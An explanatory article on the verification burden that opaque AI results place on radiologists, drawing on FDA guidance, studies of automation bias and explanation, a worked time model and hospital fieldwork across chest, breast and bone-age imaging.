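# The cost of checking unexplained AI results in radiology

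## What it means to check an AI result in radiology

Radiology is the branch of medicine that diagnoses disease from images such as X-rays, ultrasound, computed tomography (CT) and magnetic resonance imaging (MRI). A radiologist studies the images, decides what they show and signs a report, and the doctor who ordered the scan acts on it. Many hospitals now also use artificial intelligence (AI) software, which may move an urgent scan up the queue, circle a suspicious spot or draft part of the report. The software usually gives no reason for its result, so the radiologist, who remains responsible for the diagnosis, has to check it.

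As a working definition, *verification burden* is the extra time and mental effort a radiologist spends deciding whether an AI result is right. It excludes the work the radiologist would have done on the scan without AI. An *opaque result* is an AI output that comes without usable reasons for that particular case. General information about how the developers trained the software doesn't make a result less opaque.

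*Can Artificial Intelligence Really Help?*, a guide for practising radiologists, puts the number of FDA-approved AI tools in medicine at 1,524 on 1 July 2026, including 1,164 for radiology. (The FDA, the Food and Drug Administration, regulates medical devices in the United States.) These counts don't show much about how widely the tools are used. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Clinical Radiology Census 2025* reports that 75% of UK radiology departments use AI in some capacity and 58% use it to help interpret images. The overall share was 69% a year earlier, according to the College's *AI underused where it could deliver significant productivity gains, says RCR*, and every clinical director of a UK radiology department answered the survey. These percentages are shares of departments, not scans, so a department with one tool on one scanner counts as much as one that runs AI on every CT.

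### One chest CT, from worklist to signed report

Suppose an emergency department doctor suspects that a breathless patient has a pulmonary embolism, a clot in the arteries of the lung, and orders a chest CT. AI may already be involved before anyone looks at the images, since many scanners use it to help produce them. In the census, 41% of departments reported using AI for image acquisition, and the college thinks the true figure may be higher because the software is built into the scanner and goes unnoticed.

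The finished scan joins the worklist, the queue of examinations waiting for a radiologist. A triage tool analyses it and may attach a *triage flag*, an alert that the scan could contain something urgent. A flagged scan moves up the queue. Tools in the FDA's product class for this software provide no information from their image analysis beyond triage and notification, so the radiologist learns that the software flagged a possible clot, but not where it is. She has to follow the lung arteries branch by branch, as the doctor's request already required.

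Once she opens the scan, another tool may have searched it for lung nodules, small round spots that are mostly harmless and occasionally early cancers. Its output can take several forms:

- A *location mark* is a circle, box or outline around the spot.
- A *score* is a number, such as the estimated probability that the nodule is malignant.
- A *heatmap* is a coloured overlay showing which regions of the image most influenced the output.
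- A *written finding* puts the result into words, for example "6 mm solid nodule, right lower lobe".

The FDA's 2022 guidance divides this list into detection and diagnosis. Detection software directs the reader's attention to part of an image. Diagnostic software also gives an assessment, such as the likelihood, type or stage of disease. A tool that circles nodules does detection, and if it adds a malignancy score, it does diagnosis as well. Detection tools came first and remain the most widely used, according to the review *AI Revolution in Radiology, Radiation Oncology and Nuclear Medicine*.

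The last stage is the report. Newer systems can write a *draft report*, a full text that the radiologist edits and signs, though only 11% of UK departments use AI for drafting. AI can also check a report that the radiologist has dictated. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* (2026), a review of how radiologists work with these tools, describes software that compares the transcribed report with the image analysis and raises an alert only where they differ.

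### When the result appears

How much work it takes to check an AI result, such as a circle around a nodule, depends on when the radiologist sees it. In *triage* use, the result changes the order of the queue, and the radiologist may read each scan as before. In *second-reader* use, the radiologist reads the scan without AI and then looks at the result. In *concurrent* use, the result is on the screen while the radiologist reads the scan.

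Second-reader use adds a step after the radiologist's own reading, so it can't take less time than reading alone unless she hurries that reading because she knows a backup is coming. Researchers can time the added step separately. Concurrent use can save time because a mark may spare her some searching, but checking and reading then blend together, so researchers can only compare total times with and without AI. It also shows her the software's result before she has formed her own opinion, which can lead to *automation bias*, meaning that she accepts an automated result with too little checking, including when it is wrong.

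The FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), which advises manufacturers on testing detection software, lists factors besides timing that may affect how well clinicians perform with it: the size and shape of the mark, whether its border is solid or dashed, how close it is to the abnormality, how many marks there are, and whether the user knows which abnormalities the software is meant to mark. A result for one tool in one mode of use may therefore not apply to another tool or mode.

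### Checking a marked spot

Say the nodule tool has circled a spot in the lower right lung. A careful check goes roughly like this, though few radiologists will need every step for every mark:

1. She returns to the region and looks at it with the circle hidden, since the circle can cover the edge of the spot.
2. She scrolls through the neighbouring slices. A blood vessel cut crosswise looks like a round dot on one slice, but it continues as a tube on the next ones. A nodule begins and ends.
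3. She changes the contrast setting, which radiologists call the window. One setting shows fine detail in the lung, another separates fat, soft tissue and calcium. Certain patterns of calcium point to an old, healed infection.
4. She measures the spot, because size weighs heavily in the decision about follow-up.
5. She opens earlier scans, if there are any. A solid nodule that hasn't grown in two years is usually harmless.
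6. She decides whether to accept the mark, reject it or recommend another scan later.
7. Sometimes she documents a rejection, so that a colleague who sees the circle doesn't think she missed it.

Steps 1 to 6 are all part of ordinary radiology, which is why the repeated work is hard to see from outside. How much of it is extra depends on what the radiologist had already done. If she had found the nodule herself, she only needs to glance at the mark. If she had seen the spot and dismissed it as a vessel, she has to reconsider that decision. If she had not seen it at all, the whole sequence is new work, and the time may be very well spent.

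When the software marks nothing on a scan, the radiologist has no specific spot to check and must read the whole scan to confirm that the software missed nothing.

### Where is not why

A location mark shows the radiologist where to look, but not what about that place made the software respond. One tool may circle a nodule because its edge is spiky, a feature that radiologists also associate with cancer. Another may draw an identical circle because of some accident in its training images. If the software also gave a reason, such as an irregular edge or growth in diameter from 5 to 8 mm since the last scan, the radiologist could test it against the image.

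A heatmap partly explains an AI result by showing which regions of the image affected it most. In *Inside the Algorithm*, a 2023 trade-magazine article, Orenstein reports one way of making heatmaps, as described by Eliot Siegel, a radiologist at the University of Maryland. The method blanks out one region of the image at a time and records how much the prediction changes. For a pneumothorax, which is air that has leaked into the space around the lung, blanking the top of the lung should change the prediction a lot and blanking the shoulder hardly at all, so the top of the lung appears brightest. A heatmap can reveal that a model used a bad reason. Siegel had seen models that learned to predict cancer from labels on the training images that named a cancer clinic, and a heatmap could show this by highlighting the label. But when the heatmap highlights a nodule, as a radiologist would expect,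 she still doesn't know whether the nodule's edge, its density or something else led to the result.

A confidence score can help a radiologist decide how closely to check a result, even though it doesn't explain the result. To be useful for this, the score has to be calibrated, so that about 80% of the nodules that score 80% turn out to be malignant. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* recommends calibrated confidence so that radiologists can concentrate on the cases where the software's results are least certain.

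What counts as an "explanation" varies between sources. The FDA treats a mark as the output of detection software, while the 2026 review counts visualisations that link a prediction to regions of the image as part of explainability. A finding that "explanations" did or didn't save time therefore means little unless we know whether the readers saw an outline, a heatmap, a set of similar cases or written reasoning.

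### Three causes of repeated work

Missing explanations account for only some of the checking of AI results. Two other causes lead to much the same behaviour, and no explanation would remove them.

Doctors have long overridden rule-based computer warnings, such as alerts about drug interactions. Curtis Langlotz, a radiologist at Stanford, told Knowable Magazine in 2026 that they do so about half the time. A doctor can quickly weigh the rule behind such a warning against what she knows of the patient, but a neural network typically offers no rule. Charles Kahn, who edits the journal *Radiology: Artificial Intelligence*, said in the same article that the radiologist wonders whether a spot is really abnormal or whether the software has picked up something she can't see. Because she can't check the software's reasoning, she re-examines the evidence.

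*The result is often wrong.* A *false alert* is a flag on an examination or region that doesn't contain the flagged condition, and each one takes work to dismiss. *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* surveyed 65 radiologists about a tool that detects bleeding inside the skull. Only 12 agreed that false alerts were infrequent enough to be acceptable. A good explanation might make each false alert quicker to dismiss, but it wouldn't reduce the number of alerts.

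*The radiologist must read the image independently anyway.* A nodule tool doesn't look for a broken rib or an enlarged heart, but the signed report has to cover those too. Legal responsibility also stays with the radiologist who makes the final decision. In the survey of the bleeding tool, about half the radiologists trusted the output when it agreed with their own interpretation, and 2 of 65 trusted it when it conflicted with their first impression. Radiologists who trust the output only when it agrees with their own interpretation still have to read the image themselves.

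Fixing one of these problems would not fix the others. A tool that explained every mark perfectly could still produce false alerts, and a radiologist using a perfectly accurate tool would still read the whole scan until the rules, and her confidence in the tool, changed. So if a study adds heatmaps and reading time stays the same, the heatmaps may be useless, or the readers may have been doing a full independent reading that no heatmap could have shortened.

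In practice, the causes of delay occur together. One radiologist told the Royal College of Radiologists that AI helps in some aspects of acute stroke imaging but slows reporting, because the result needs checking, is often incorrect, and then needs an explanation in the report. The radiologist complained mostly about errors and did not mention the lack of a reason for the AI's result. Raym Geis, a radiologist in Colorado, told Orenstein in an interview that he doubted explainability would be as useful as it seems, because verifying outputs and working out why they are wrong is itself a chore that takes significant time. Siegel expected explanations to help most when he disagreed with the software. The two views are compatible if disagreements are rare and explanations appear only when they occur.

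### What the measures capture

Nobody can time verification burden directly, because nobody can observe how long the same radiologist would have spent on the same scan, at the same moment, without the AI result. Each of the measures below captures part of it.

| Measure | What it is | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Of the cases with the condition, the share that the tool flags | False alerts: a tool that flags everything scores 100% |
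| Specificity | Of the cases without the condition, the share that the tool leaves unflagged | Missed disease, and how many false alerts a day's work contains |
| Positive predictive value | The share of flags that are correct | Missed disease, and the work that each flag causes |
| Reading time | Time from opening an examination to finishing its interpretation or report (studies stop the clock at different points) | Mental effort, and how much of the time went on checking |
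| Turnaround time | Time from the order or scan to the final report, including the queue | Whether anyone read faster |
| Rated workload | The radiologist's own rating of how demanding the work was | Actual minutes, and which part of the task caused the strain |

Of the accuracy measures, positive predictive value is closest to what a radiologist experiences, because she meets the flags one by one. It depends heavily on how common the condition is. If $p$ is the share of scans that contain it, then

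$$\text{PPV} = \frac{\text{sensitivity} \times p}{\text{sensitivity} \times p + (1 - \text{specificity}) \times (1 - p)}.$$

Two hospitals each run the same hypothetical AI tool, with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, on scans from 1,000 patients. At the first, 200 patients have the condition, so the tool produces 180 correct flags and 80 false ones, a positive predictive value of 69%. At the second, only 20 have it, so the tool produces 18 correct flags and 98 false ones, and the value drops to 16%. Because more than five in six flags are false at the second hospital, the radiologist there may reasonably conclude that the tool is bad.

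Time measures can also mislead. Average reading time can fall even when flagged scans take as long to read as before. This happened in a prospective study of 18,680 chest X-rays described in *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology*, where the time saved came from images on which the software had detected nothing. Turnaround time can improve without any change in reading. In one hospital deployment that the review cites, AI moved suspected pulmonary embolisms up the queue, and the mean turnaround for scans that did contain a clot fell from 59.9 to 47.6 minutes. Those patients benefited, but the shorter turnaround doesn't show how much time radiologists spent checking the flags.

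Researchers often measure mental effort with the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire on which people rate a task on six scales: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and their own performance. It can detect effort that reading time doesn't show, such as when a radiologist keeps her pace by concentrating harder. But she rates the task as a whole, so a high score after a session with AI could come from opaque results, false alerts or a difficult set of scans. Separating these causes requires a comparison that uses the same scans and changes only one thing about the AI.

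## When checking costs more time than the AI saves

An explanation saves a radiologist time only if it makes the AI's result easier to check, but developers usually design explanations to describe how a model arrived at its output. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, blame this mismatch for the disappointing results of many experiments with explanations. They consider only the situation in which an AI makes a recommendation about a single case, with or without an explanation, and a person makes the final decision.

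### An explanation has to make the answer checkable

Fok and Weld want to know when a person and an AI together do better than either would alone, by being more accurate or by deciding more cheaply. They call this *complementary performance*. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. To do better than both, the person has to accept the AI's correct recommendations and reject its wrong ones. Someone who can't tell them apart can only trust the AI blindly or ignore it.
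2. An explanation helps only to the extent that it lets the person *verify* the recommendation, meaning find out whether it is correct, for less effort than solving the problem from scratch.
3. Most explanations don't do this. They list the features that influenced the model, and a model can rely on sensible features and still be wrong.
4. Many tasks don't allow easy verification with any explanation, for instance because the right answer depends on facts that neither the person nor the AI can observe.

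So explanations will rarely improve decisions, however well they describe the model.

An AI's solution to a maze is easy to check. Finding a path from the entrance to the exit can take a long time, but following one the AI has drawn is quick, so the person catches the AI's mistakes and has to solve only the mazes it got wrong. If the drawn path runs through a wall, the person knows that the explanation is bad, but another path may still exist. Checking is harder when the question is which of three exits is closest. A path to the recommended exit doesn't answer that, and Fok and Weld conjecture that the person would need to see the shortest path to all three. Many diagnoses resemble the maze with three exits. An irregular edge fits a cancer but may also fit a scar, and a reason in favour of one diagnosis doesn't show how well the others fit.

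Fok and Weld list 29 combinations of study and task. In five of them, the explanation let people verify the AI's answer, and all five showed complementary performance. Of the 24 where it did not, only three showed complementary performance. People also did well in those three with just the recommendation and a confidence score, so the explanations may have added nothing. However, Fok and Weld themselves judged which explanations allowed verification, after the results were known, and none of the tasks was reading a medical scan.

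One objection to the second step is that an explanation might expose a badly wrong model even if it can't verify the answer. Fok and Weld accept this, and give the example of software that classifies lung cancer on CT but highlights an artefact outside the lung, which should worry the radiologist. They expect such cases to be rare, because a model often makes a bad decision on plausible grounds, and then the explanation raises no suspicion. A model can also be right for a bad reason. A radiologist who notices the bad reason may reject a correct result, and even if she doesn't, she has to work out the answer herself and saves no time.

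### A marked nodule and a bare risk score

If the question is whether there is a nodule at the circled spot on the chest CT, the circle works much like the path through the maze. A chest CT can have hundreds of slices, and the circle directs the radiologist to a few of them, where she can tell whether the spot is a nodule or a vessel. She can therefore check the answer even though the circle gives no reason for it. As in the maze, the check is one-sided, because dismissing a false mark doesn't tell her that the rest of the lung is clear.

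If the question is whether the nodule is cancer, the circle is no use. The answer may have to come from a biopsy, or from another scan months later. A stated reason could help if she can check it on the images, such as growth since the last scan. Here Fok and Weld make a claim that many people who work on explanations would resist. For a single decision, they argue, it matters less whether an explanation is *faithful*, meaning that it describes what the model really computed, than whether the person can use it to verify the answer. If the software reports that the nodule has grown by 3 mm, the radiologist can measure it herself. The growth is evidence of cancer even if the software arrived at its result in some other way. (An engineer who wants to know whether the model will work at another hospital needs the faithful explanation.)

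Other software reads the same CT and reports only that the patient has a 7% risk of lung cancer within six years, which gives the radiologist no spot to look at. She could reread the whole scan and form her own estimate, but if she arrives at 3%, she can't tell which number is better. Waiting won't settle it either, because most patients stay free of the disease for those six years whether their risk is 3% or 7%. Fok and Weld make a similar point about predicting whether a defendant will reoffend, which nobody can know from the facts on file. Only a test on a large number of patients can show whether the risk score is calibrated.

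### When people skip the check

People who can check an AI's answer still decide whether it is worth the trouble. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, describe this as a choice between doing the task alone, verifying the AI's answer and accepting it. People weigh the effort of each option against its benefit in correct answers, and accepting takes hardly any effort. An explanation should therefore change behaviour only when it greatly reduces the effort of verifying. Vasconcelos and colleagues suspect that earlier experiments found no benefit from explanations because reading them took about as much effort as doing the task.

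They tested this on 731 online workers in five studies. In the basic task, people picked a maze's true exit from four options, with a suggestion from a simulated AI. The AI was right 80% of the time, about as often as people working alone. The researchers measured *overreliance*, the share of the AI's wrong answers that people accepted. Highlighting the AI's path made no clear difference on small and medium mazes, but it reduced overreliance on the largest ones, which were 50 by 50 squares. When the same path appeared as written directions ("left, up, right") beside the maze, people accepted about as many wrong answers as with no explanation. In another version, the highlight turned blue once the path had crossed a wall, and nobody accepted a wrong answer, though only 15 people saw that version. Overreliance also fell when each correct maze paid 50 cents instead of one cent.

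The result for written directions should worry anyone who plans to put a written explanation next to a scan, because the radiologist has to find everything the explanation mentions on the images. But in the mazes, the simulated AI's wrong paths always went through a wall, so anyone who looked carefully could find the error. A wrong explanation of a CT result seldom contains such an obvious mistake. The experiments also measured accepted errors rather than time, so they show when people bother to check but not how long checking takes.

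Lyell and Coiera (2017), in *Automation bias and verification complexity*, reviewed 40 studies, selected from 890 papers found in a search of the literature from 1983 to 2015. In all 40, people could have done the task by hand and could have checked the automation. The review found automation bias even when people had only one task, although it was usually thought to arise only when they had several at once. These single tasks typically involved diagnosis rather than monitoring and had high *verification complexity*, which is roughly the amount of information a person must process to check whether the automation is right. Reading a CT with AI fits that description well. However, only 6 of the 40 studies came from health care, and few reported whether the bias was statistically significant against a control condition. The link to complexity is a pattern across very different studies, all of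 them older than today's AI tools.

An experiment on prescribing gives more direct evidence. Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera (2019), in *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors*, had 120 medical students in their final two years prescribe drugs for fictional patients on a simulated system. One drug on each patient's list was dangerous for that patient. The software warned about that drug in some scenarios, missed it and warned about a harmless one in others, and gave no warnings in the rest. The students could look up any drug in a built-in reference, and the researchers had told them that the alerts could be wrong.

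Students without alerts spent 34% of their task time in the drug reference, compared with 18.2% for students with correct alerts and 26.6% for those with incorrect alerts. These figures cover only the scenarios in which a student opened the reference, about two thirds of the total. When the alerts were wrong, fewer students looked up the dangerous drug than when there were no alerts, and those who didn't look it up missed the danger more often. Even among students who looked up the drug behind a false alert, 45.9% followed the alert, although the reference contradicted it.

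Less checking isn't always a mistake. The first paper on this experiment, *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (2017), reports that correct alerts greatly reduced prescribing errors, so students who got them checked less and prescribed more safely. But they couldn't know whether an alert was correct without checking, and the paper adds that attempts to get people to verify more have had little success.

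The participants were students working with drug alerts under no time pressure, and experienced doctors might behave differently. But radiologists do follow wrong suggestions. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which the share of images that very experienced readers rated correctly fell from 82.3% to 45.5% when a simulated AI suggested the wrong category. This makes reading times hard to interpret, because if radiologists read faster by checking less when they have the AI, the skipped checks will look like a benefit in a study that measures only time.

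### How many flags are right

Fok and Weld give a calculation that shows how much it matters to leave time out. Suppose a person classifies images with 80% accuracy, and an AI is right only 10% of the time but explains itself well enough that the person can always tell when it is right. She accepts the AI's answer when it is correct and otherwise solves the problem herself, so together they reach $0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.8 = 82\%$. Even an AI that is usually wrong improves accuracy if its answers can be verified. But she has to check every answer and reject nine out of ten, and for a busy radiologist, a gain of two percentage points might not be worth that time.

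Real tools are far more accurate than that, but false alerts can still outnumber correct ones when a condition is rare, as at the second hospital in the earlier example. In another invented example, software with the same 90% sensitivity and specificity checks 1,000 head CTs for bleeding, and 30 of them show it. The software flags 27 of the 30 bleeds. It also flags 10% of the 970 scans without bleeding, or 97 false alerts. The positive predictive value is $27/(27 + 97) = 27/124$, or about 22%. For half of the flags to be right at the same sensitivity, the software could raise only 27 false alerts, which requires a specificity of about 97.2%.

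The AI is right much more often about the 876 unflagged scans, of which 873, or 99.7%, have no bleeding. That is less impressive than it sounds, because 97% of all the scans have no bleeding. A radiologist might reasonably decide to examine flagged scans closely and read the others faster, but the three missed bleeds are all among the scans she would read faster.

### Adding up the seconds

A simple model shows when the checking outweighs the saving. It is an illustration with invented numbers, not a result from any study:

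$$\text{net saving per case} = s - v - f \times c$$

Here $s$ is the search time the AI saves on an average scan, $v$ is the time it takes to view the AI result, $f$ is the share of scans the AI flags, and $c$ is the time it takes to check one flag. We assume that $v$ is 3 seconds and $c$ is 90 seconds, and take $f$ from the head CT example, where the software flagged 124 of 1,000 scans, or 12.4%. Checking then takes an average of $0.124 \times 90 \approx 11.2$ seconds per scan.

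| Situation | Calculation (seconds) | Net saving per case |
|---|---|---|
| AI saves 18 seconds of searching | 18 − 3 − 11.2 | about 4 seconds |
| AI saves no searching, as in second-reader use | 0 − 3 − 11.2 | about −14 seconds |

Over 1,000 scans, the first situation saves a little more than an hour and the second adds almost four hours, even though the software and its accuracy are the same in both.

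The AI saves the radiologist an average of 4 seconds per scan, because she gains 15 seconds on each unflagged scan but loses 75 on each flagged one. She may well remember the flagged scans and wrongly conclude that the AI slows her down overall. With these numbers, the AI stops saving time once it flags one scan in six.

If an explanation takes 5 seconds to read and halves the time to check a flag, from 90 seconds to 45, the shorter checks save about 5.6 seconds per scan on average. If the software displays an explanation with every scan, the radiologist spends 5 seconds reading each one, and the net gain is only about 0.6 seconds per scan. If it displays explanations only on flagged scans, reading them takes an average of 0.6 seconds per scan, and the net gain is about 5 seconds. To break even, an explanation has to cut checking time by 45% if it appears on every scan, but by 6% if it appears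 only on flagged scans. The choice of when to display an explanation can therefore matter as much as its quality.

When radiologists use AI as a second reader, explanations on flagged scans reduce the time lost from about 14 seconds to about 9. Even an explanation that removed all checking would leave a loss of 3 seconds, the time it takes to look at the result.

The model's figure for the time added by correct flags is also too high. If the radiologist would have found and examined the bleed anyway, most of those 90 seconds aren't extra work. If correct flags add no time and only the 97 false alerts take 90 seconds each, the net saving in the first situation rises from about 4 seconds to about 6.

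The most serious omission from a model that counts only time is missed findings. The radiologist saves the 18 seconds by searching less, because the software has already searched, so if it has missed a bleed, she is more likely to miss it too. A flag can also lead her to a bleed that she would have overlooked, and then the 90 seconds would be well spent.

The formula also leaves out fatigue, interruptions, and the time a radiologist spends documenting why she rejected a flag. By the fiftieth false alert she may need only 30 seconds, either because she has learned what causes the software's errors or because she is tired and has stopped looking properly. The formula would show the same improvement in both cases. It also assumes that an explanation always helps, although some, including misleading heatmaps, can lengthen a check or misdirect it. Using the formula for a real department would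 require replacing the invented 90 seconds with measured times for false alerts.

### Reasons or proven accuracy

A more accurate tool would also reduce the time spent checking. In the head CT example, raising specificity from 90% to 95% would cut flags from 124 to about 75 and save 4.4 seconds per scan, almost as much as adding explanations to flagged scans would save. People have long disagreed about whether hospitals should insist on explanations or on proven accuracy, mostly for reasons other than time.

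Lim, Schaefer and Savulescu (2026), in *Critical Engagement*, argue that doctors benefit from knowing the reasons for an AI's recommendation. They imagine a doctor who prefers one treatment while an AI model recommends another. She looks at how the model reached its recommendation and sees that the patient's ethnicity played a part. She investigates, finds that people of that ethnicity more often have a genetic disposition to a disease she had overlooked, and changes her mind. If the model had been opaque and she had deferred to it, the patient would have done just as well, but the doctor would have learned nothing she could use with the next patient. Lim and colleagues also quote the philosophers Kempt and Nagel, who wrote that without an explanation a disagreement "is not resolved but merely decided in favour of one side". This fits the survey of teleradiologists, who rarely trusted the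 bleeding tool when it contradicted them, since it flagged scans without giving reasons they could assess.

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam call current approaches to explainable AI in health care a "false hope" in the title of their 2021 article in *The Lancet Digital Health*. They would rather have developers validate their models rigorously than have regulators or hospitals require an explanation for each patient. Fok and Weld cite the article for a related concern, that explanations can add work. Many explanations come from a separate method that only approximates the model, so the doctor has to judge whether to trust the explanation as well as the result. Fok and Weld doubt that this matters much in practice, because experiments comparing such approximations with models people can read directly found no significant difference in decisions.

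The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Lim and colleagues agree that developers can test a model's reliability without knowing how it works, by comparing its outputs with existing data. They also agree that gains in accuracy or efficiency can outweigh the value of transparency. They count an explanation as transparent only if it closely matches what the model does, and they leave open whether such explanations are possible for the most capable models.

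Whether a radiologist can check an AI result herself depends on the kind of result. Only validation can test the 7% risk score, because nobody can check it on one patient. For the head CT flags, validation shows that about 22% are right, but she still has to open all 124 to find the 27 correct ones. A checkable reason for each flag could save her time. The doctor in Lim and colleagues' example made a better decision but didn't save time, because she investigated further, which took longer than deferring to the model or ignoring it. Hospitals may want explanations because of that benefit, even if reading slows down.

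## How radiologists deal with unexplained results: fieldwork and surveys

A radiologist with a full worklist may decide that an unexplained AI result isn't worth checking. In *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022) observed 40 radiologists in three departments of one US hospital. None of the three AI tools gave reasons for its results. In one department, the radiologists examined the results closely and often changed their minds. In the other two, they mostly kept their own opinion.

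### Ten months at Urbanside

The hospital, called Urbanside in the paper, is a teaching hospital in a major city. Starting in January 2019, the researchers spent more than 500 hours over ten months in its chest, breast and paediatric imaging departments. They took notes on over 1,000 cases, including some that the radiologists read without AI, and held 33 interviews, mostly informal and during work or short breaks. Radiologists at Urbanside often explain their reasoning aloud to students, so the researchers heard doubts that would not appear in a report.

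All three tools used neural networks and had good published test results. The radiologists used them as second readers. Current software may make fewer errors than these 2019 tools, but radiologists still face the same choice when a result contradicts their own reading.

In *Diagnostic Doubt and Artificial Intelligence*, Lebovitz (2019) described an earlier stage of the fieldwork, covering 34 radiologists and over 500 diagnostic decisions. About a third of the decisions, roughly 170, involved AI. She argued that the AI tools made routine tasks less routine. A radiologist who would otherwise have finished a case now had to deal with a conflicting opinion and weigh the extra time against the chance of a more accurate diagnosis.

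### Lung nodules: checking every mark

Chest radiologists worried most about finding every nodule. A CT can show hundreds of small white circles that are only normal tissue or bone, and a rib can hide a real nodule. They worried less about judging whether a nodule was likely to be cancer, because they had fairly explicit criteria such as size and growth.

After searching the scan herself, the radiologist clicked an icon and the display jumped to the first spot the AI had circled. If the AI agreed with her, she quickly finished the report, and if neither had found a nodule, she felt more confident in the report. But the two disagreed in most of the cases the researchers observed. Sometimes the AI hadn't circled a nodule she had found. More often, it had circled spots she hadn't identified as nodules.

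The radiologists then took most of the steps of a careful check, including scrolling through the neighbouring slices and looking at earlier scans. Lebovitz and colleagues call this *AI interrogation*, the process by which an expert works out how the AI's claim relates to her own. The name is slightly misleading, because the radiologists could not question the software. They examined the patient's images instead, and never learned why the tool had drawn the circle.

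These checks often changed the diagnosis. The AI had circled three spots that one radiologist, Dr. T, hadn't marked. He examined each of them and added two to his findings. Dr. F checked two unexpected circles, recognised parts of the bones protruding into view, and rejected both. Radiologists who overruled the AI like this were more confident in their diagnosis than before, and Dr. F thought the checking was "worth the extra time".

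The department came to depend on the tool. When the AI results for one CT failed to load, Dr. V messaged the technician, then phoned, and read another case while she waited. She then went through the scan several more times and reluctantly wrote the report without AI. An estimate of the time AI takes up in a department should include delays like this, which don't come from checking results.

The chest radiologists ended up more certain, but it's unclear whether they were right more often, because the researchers didn't compare the final diagnoses with what later happened to the patients. If the tool tended to circle harmless spots that still looked like nodules after a careful check, the radiologists could have become more confident and less accurate.

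### Mammograms: a glance and a dismissal

Breast radiologists at Urbanside each read mammograms for over 100 patients on a typical day and spent less than three minutes on a case. They found it hard to spot small abnormalities and even harder to judge whether they were malignant, since cancerous breast tissue can look much like healthy tissue.

The AI tool marked suspicious places with a star for a mass, a triangle for calcifications (tiny flecks of calcium that can be an early sign of cancer) and a plus sign for both. These marks gave slightly more information than the plain circles on the chest CTs, but they didn't show what made one place suspicious and another not. Dr. C didn't understand why the tool had marked certain calcifications when others on the same image looked identical to her.

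Again, the AI and the radiologist disagreed in most of the observed cases, usually because the tool had marked places the radiologist had not. The breast radiologists looked at these marks briefly and dismissed most of them as false alerts. Dr. Z knew from earlier images that one marked mass had been there for years. Dr. K called the tool "just another step for me to do". A missing mark didn't change their minds either. Dr. I said she couldn't cancel the biopsy of a spot that worried her just because the tool classified it as normal.

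A radiologist who has already examined a spot and decided it is harmless may need only a glance to confirm that, so this isn't necessarily carelessness. But nobody at Urbanside could tell which dismissals were mistakes. In one case, a radiologist had called a patient back for more imaging because of a spot that the AI hadn't marked, and Dr. L judged it benign after seeing the new images. Perhaps relying on the AI would have spared the patient a visit, or perhaps the AI had failed to detect the spot. Lebovitz and colleagues note that they can't tell whether the AI was correct without following the patient for longer.

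### Bone age: an easy task becomes doubtful

Bone age is an estimate of how mature a child's skeleton is. Doctors use it to help decide whether to treat delayed growth with daily hormone injections. The radiologist compares an X-ray of the child's hand with a textbook that has one standard image for each year of age, picks the closest match, and looks up whether that age is normal for the child. Urbanside's paediatric radiologists thought this was straightforward and looked forward to having a computer help.

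The radiologists' AI tool put its age estimate straight into the report, along with a label of "normal" or "abnormal". The estimate roughly matched the radiologist's own in about a third of cases. In the others, radiologists who had felt sure of themselves began to doubt either the tool or their own reading. The tool also gave ages such as 11 years 8 months. Radiologists couldn't estimate age that precisely themselves and had no way to test the tool's precision.

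Dr. D judged one boy's bone age to be between 8 and 9 years, then saw that the AI had put it between 9 and 10. She tried to find out why, but she had only the same X-ray and textbook, so she looked at both again and kept her estimate. Her colleagues rarely changed their estimates either.

In published studies, the tool had agreed with paediatric radiologists on "normal" or "abnormal" in over 95% of cases. That is compatible with all the disagreement at Urbanside, because two age estimates that differ by a year can both be normal for the same child. The radiologists may not have investigated further partly because it matters less which estimate is right if the verdict is the same either way.

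Dr. D gives more weight to the finger bones than to the wrist, and she wanted to know whether the tool did the same. An explanation such as a heatmap could have given her at least a partial answer. Lebovitz and colleagues found published material showing that the tool's underlying algorithm could produce heatmaps, but Urbanside hadn't implemented them.

### Why the departments responded differently

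All three tools were opaque and often contradicted the radiologists, but the departments spent different amounts of time checking the results, so opacity alone doesn't explain how long checking took. The chest radiologists spent extra time on most disagreements and benefited from it, while the breast radiologists hardly checked and so spent little extra time.

Lebovitz and colleagues suggest three possible reasons: how much the tool reduced the radiologists' uncertainty, how much time pressure they were under, and how much the images and other technology helped them check a result. The table compares the departments.

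| | Lung nodules | Breast cancer | Bone age |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI output | Circle | Star, triangle or plus sign | Age in years and months, "normal" or "abnormal" |
| Hardest part of the task | Finding every nodule | Judging whether a finding is malignant | Nothing especially hard |
| Material for checking | CT slices, earlier scans | Eight mammogram views, earlier mammograms, sometimes ultrasound | One X-ray and a textbook |
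| Time | Heavy workload, no figure per case | Under 3 minutes per case | 7 or 8 cases a day, among 40 to 50 other examinations |
| Usual response to disagreement | Close check, often a new opinion | Brief look, then dismissal | Second look at the same X-ray, same opinion |

Time pressure fits what happened in the breast department well, since looking closely at several marks could easily double a three-minute reading. But the chest radiologists still made time to look closely, even though they were also under strong pressure to work quickly.

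The explanation that radiologists lack *material for checking* fits the bone age case, where Dr. D wanted to investigate but had nothing new to look at. It fits the breast department much less well, because the radiologists there had three-dimensional views and earlier mammograms and used them in their own readings.

*The value of the tool* fits all three departments, but the argument is partly circular. The chest radiologists valued their tool because their checks occasionally found a real nodule. The breast radiologists stopped looking closely after years of marks they considered useless. That made it hard for them to notice if the mammography tool got better, and the manufacturer had updated it several times since the hospital bought it.

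Fok and Weld's argument about verification suggests another reason. The chest radiologists worried most about missing a nodule, and a circle on a chest CT gives them an answer they can check. A mark on a mammogram shows where to look, but the breast radiologists' harder problem was deciding whether the spot was cancer. A bone age of 11 years 8 months, like a bare risk score, gives the radiologist no particular place to look.

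The three departments differ in many ways at once, so we can't tell from the study which of the four plausible explanations matters most. To find out, someone would have to change one thing at a time, for instance by giving the breast radiologists twice as long per case and seeing whether they began to check the marks.

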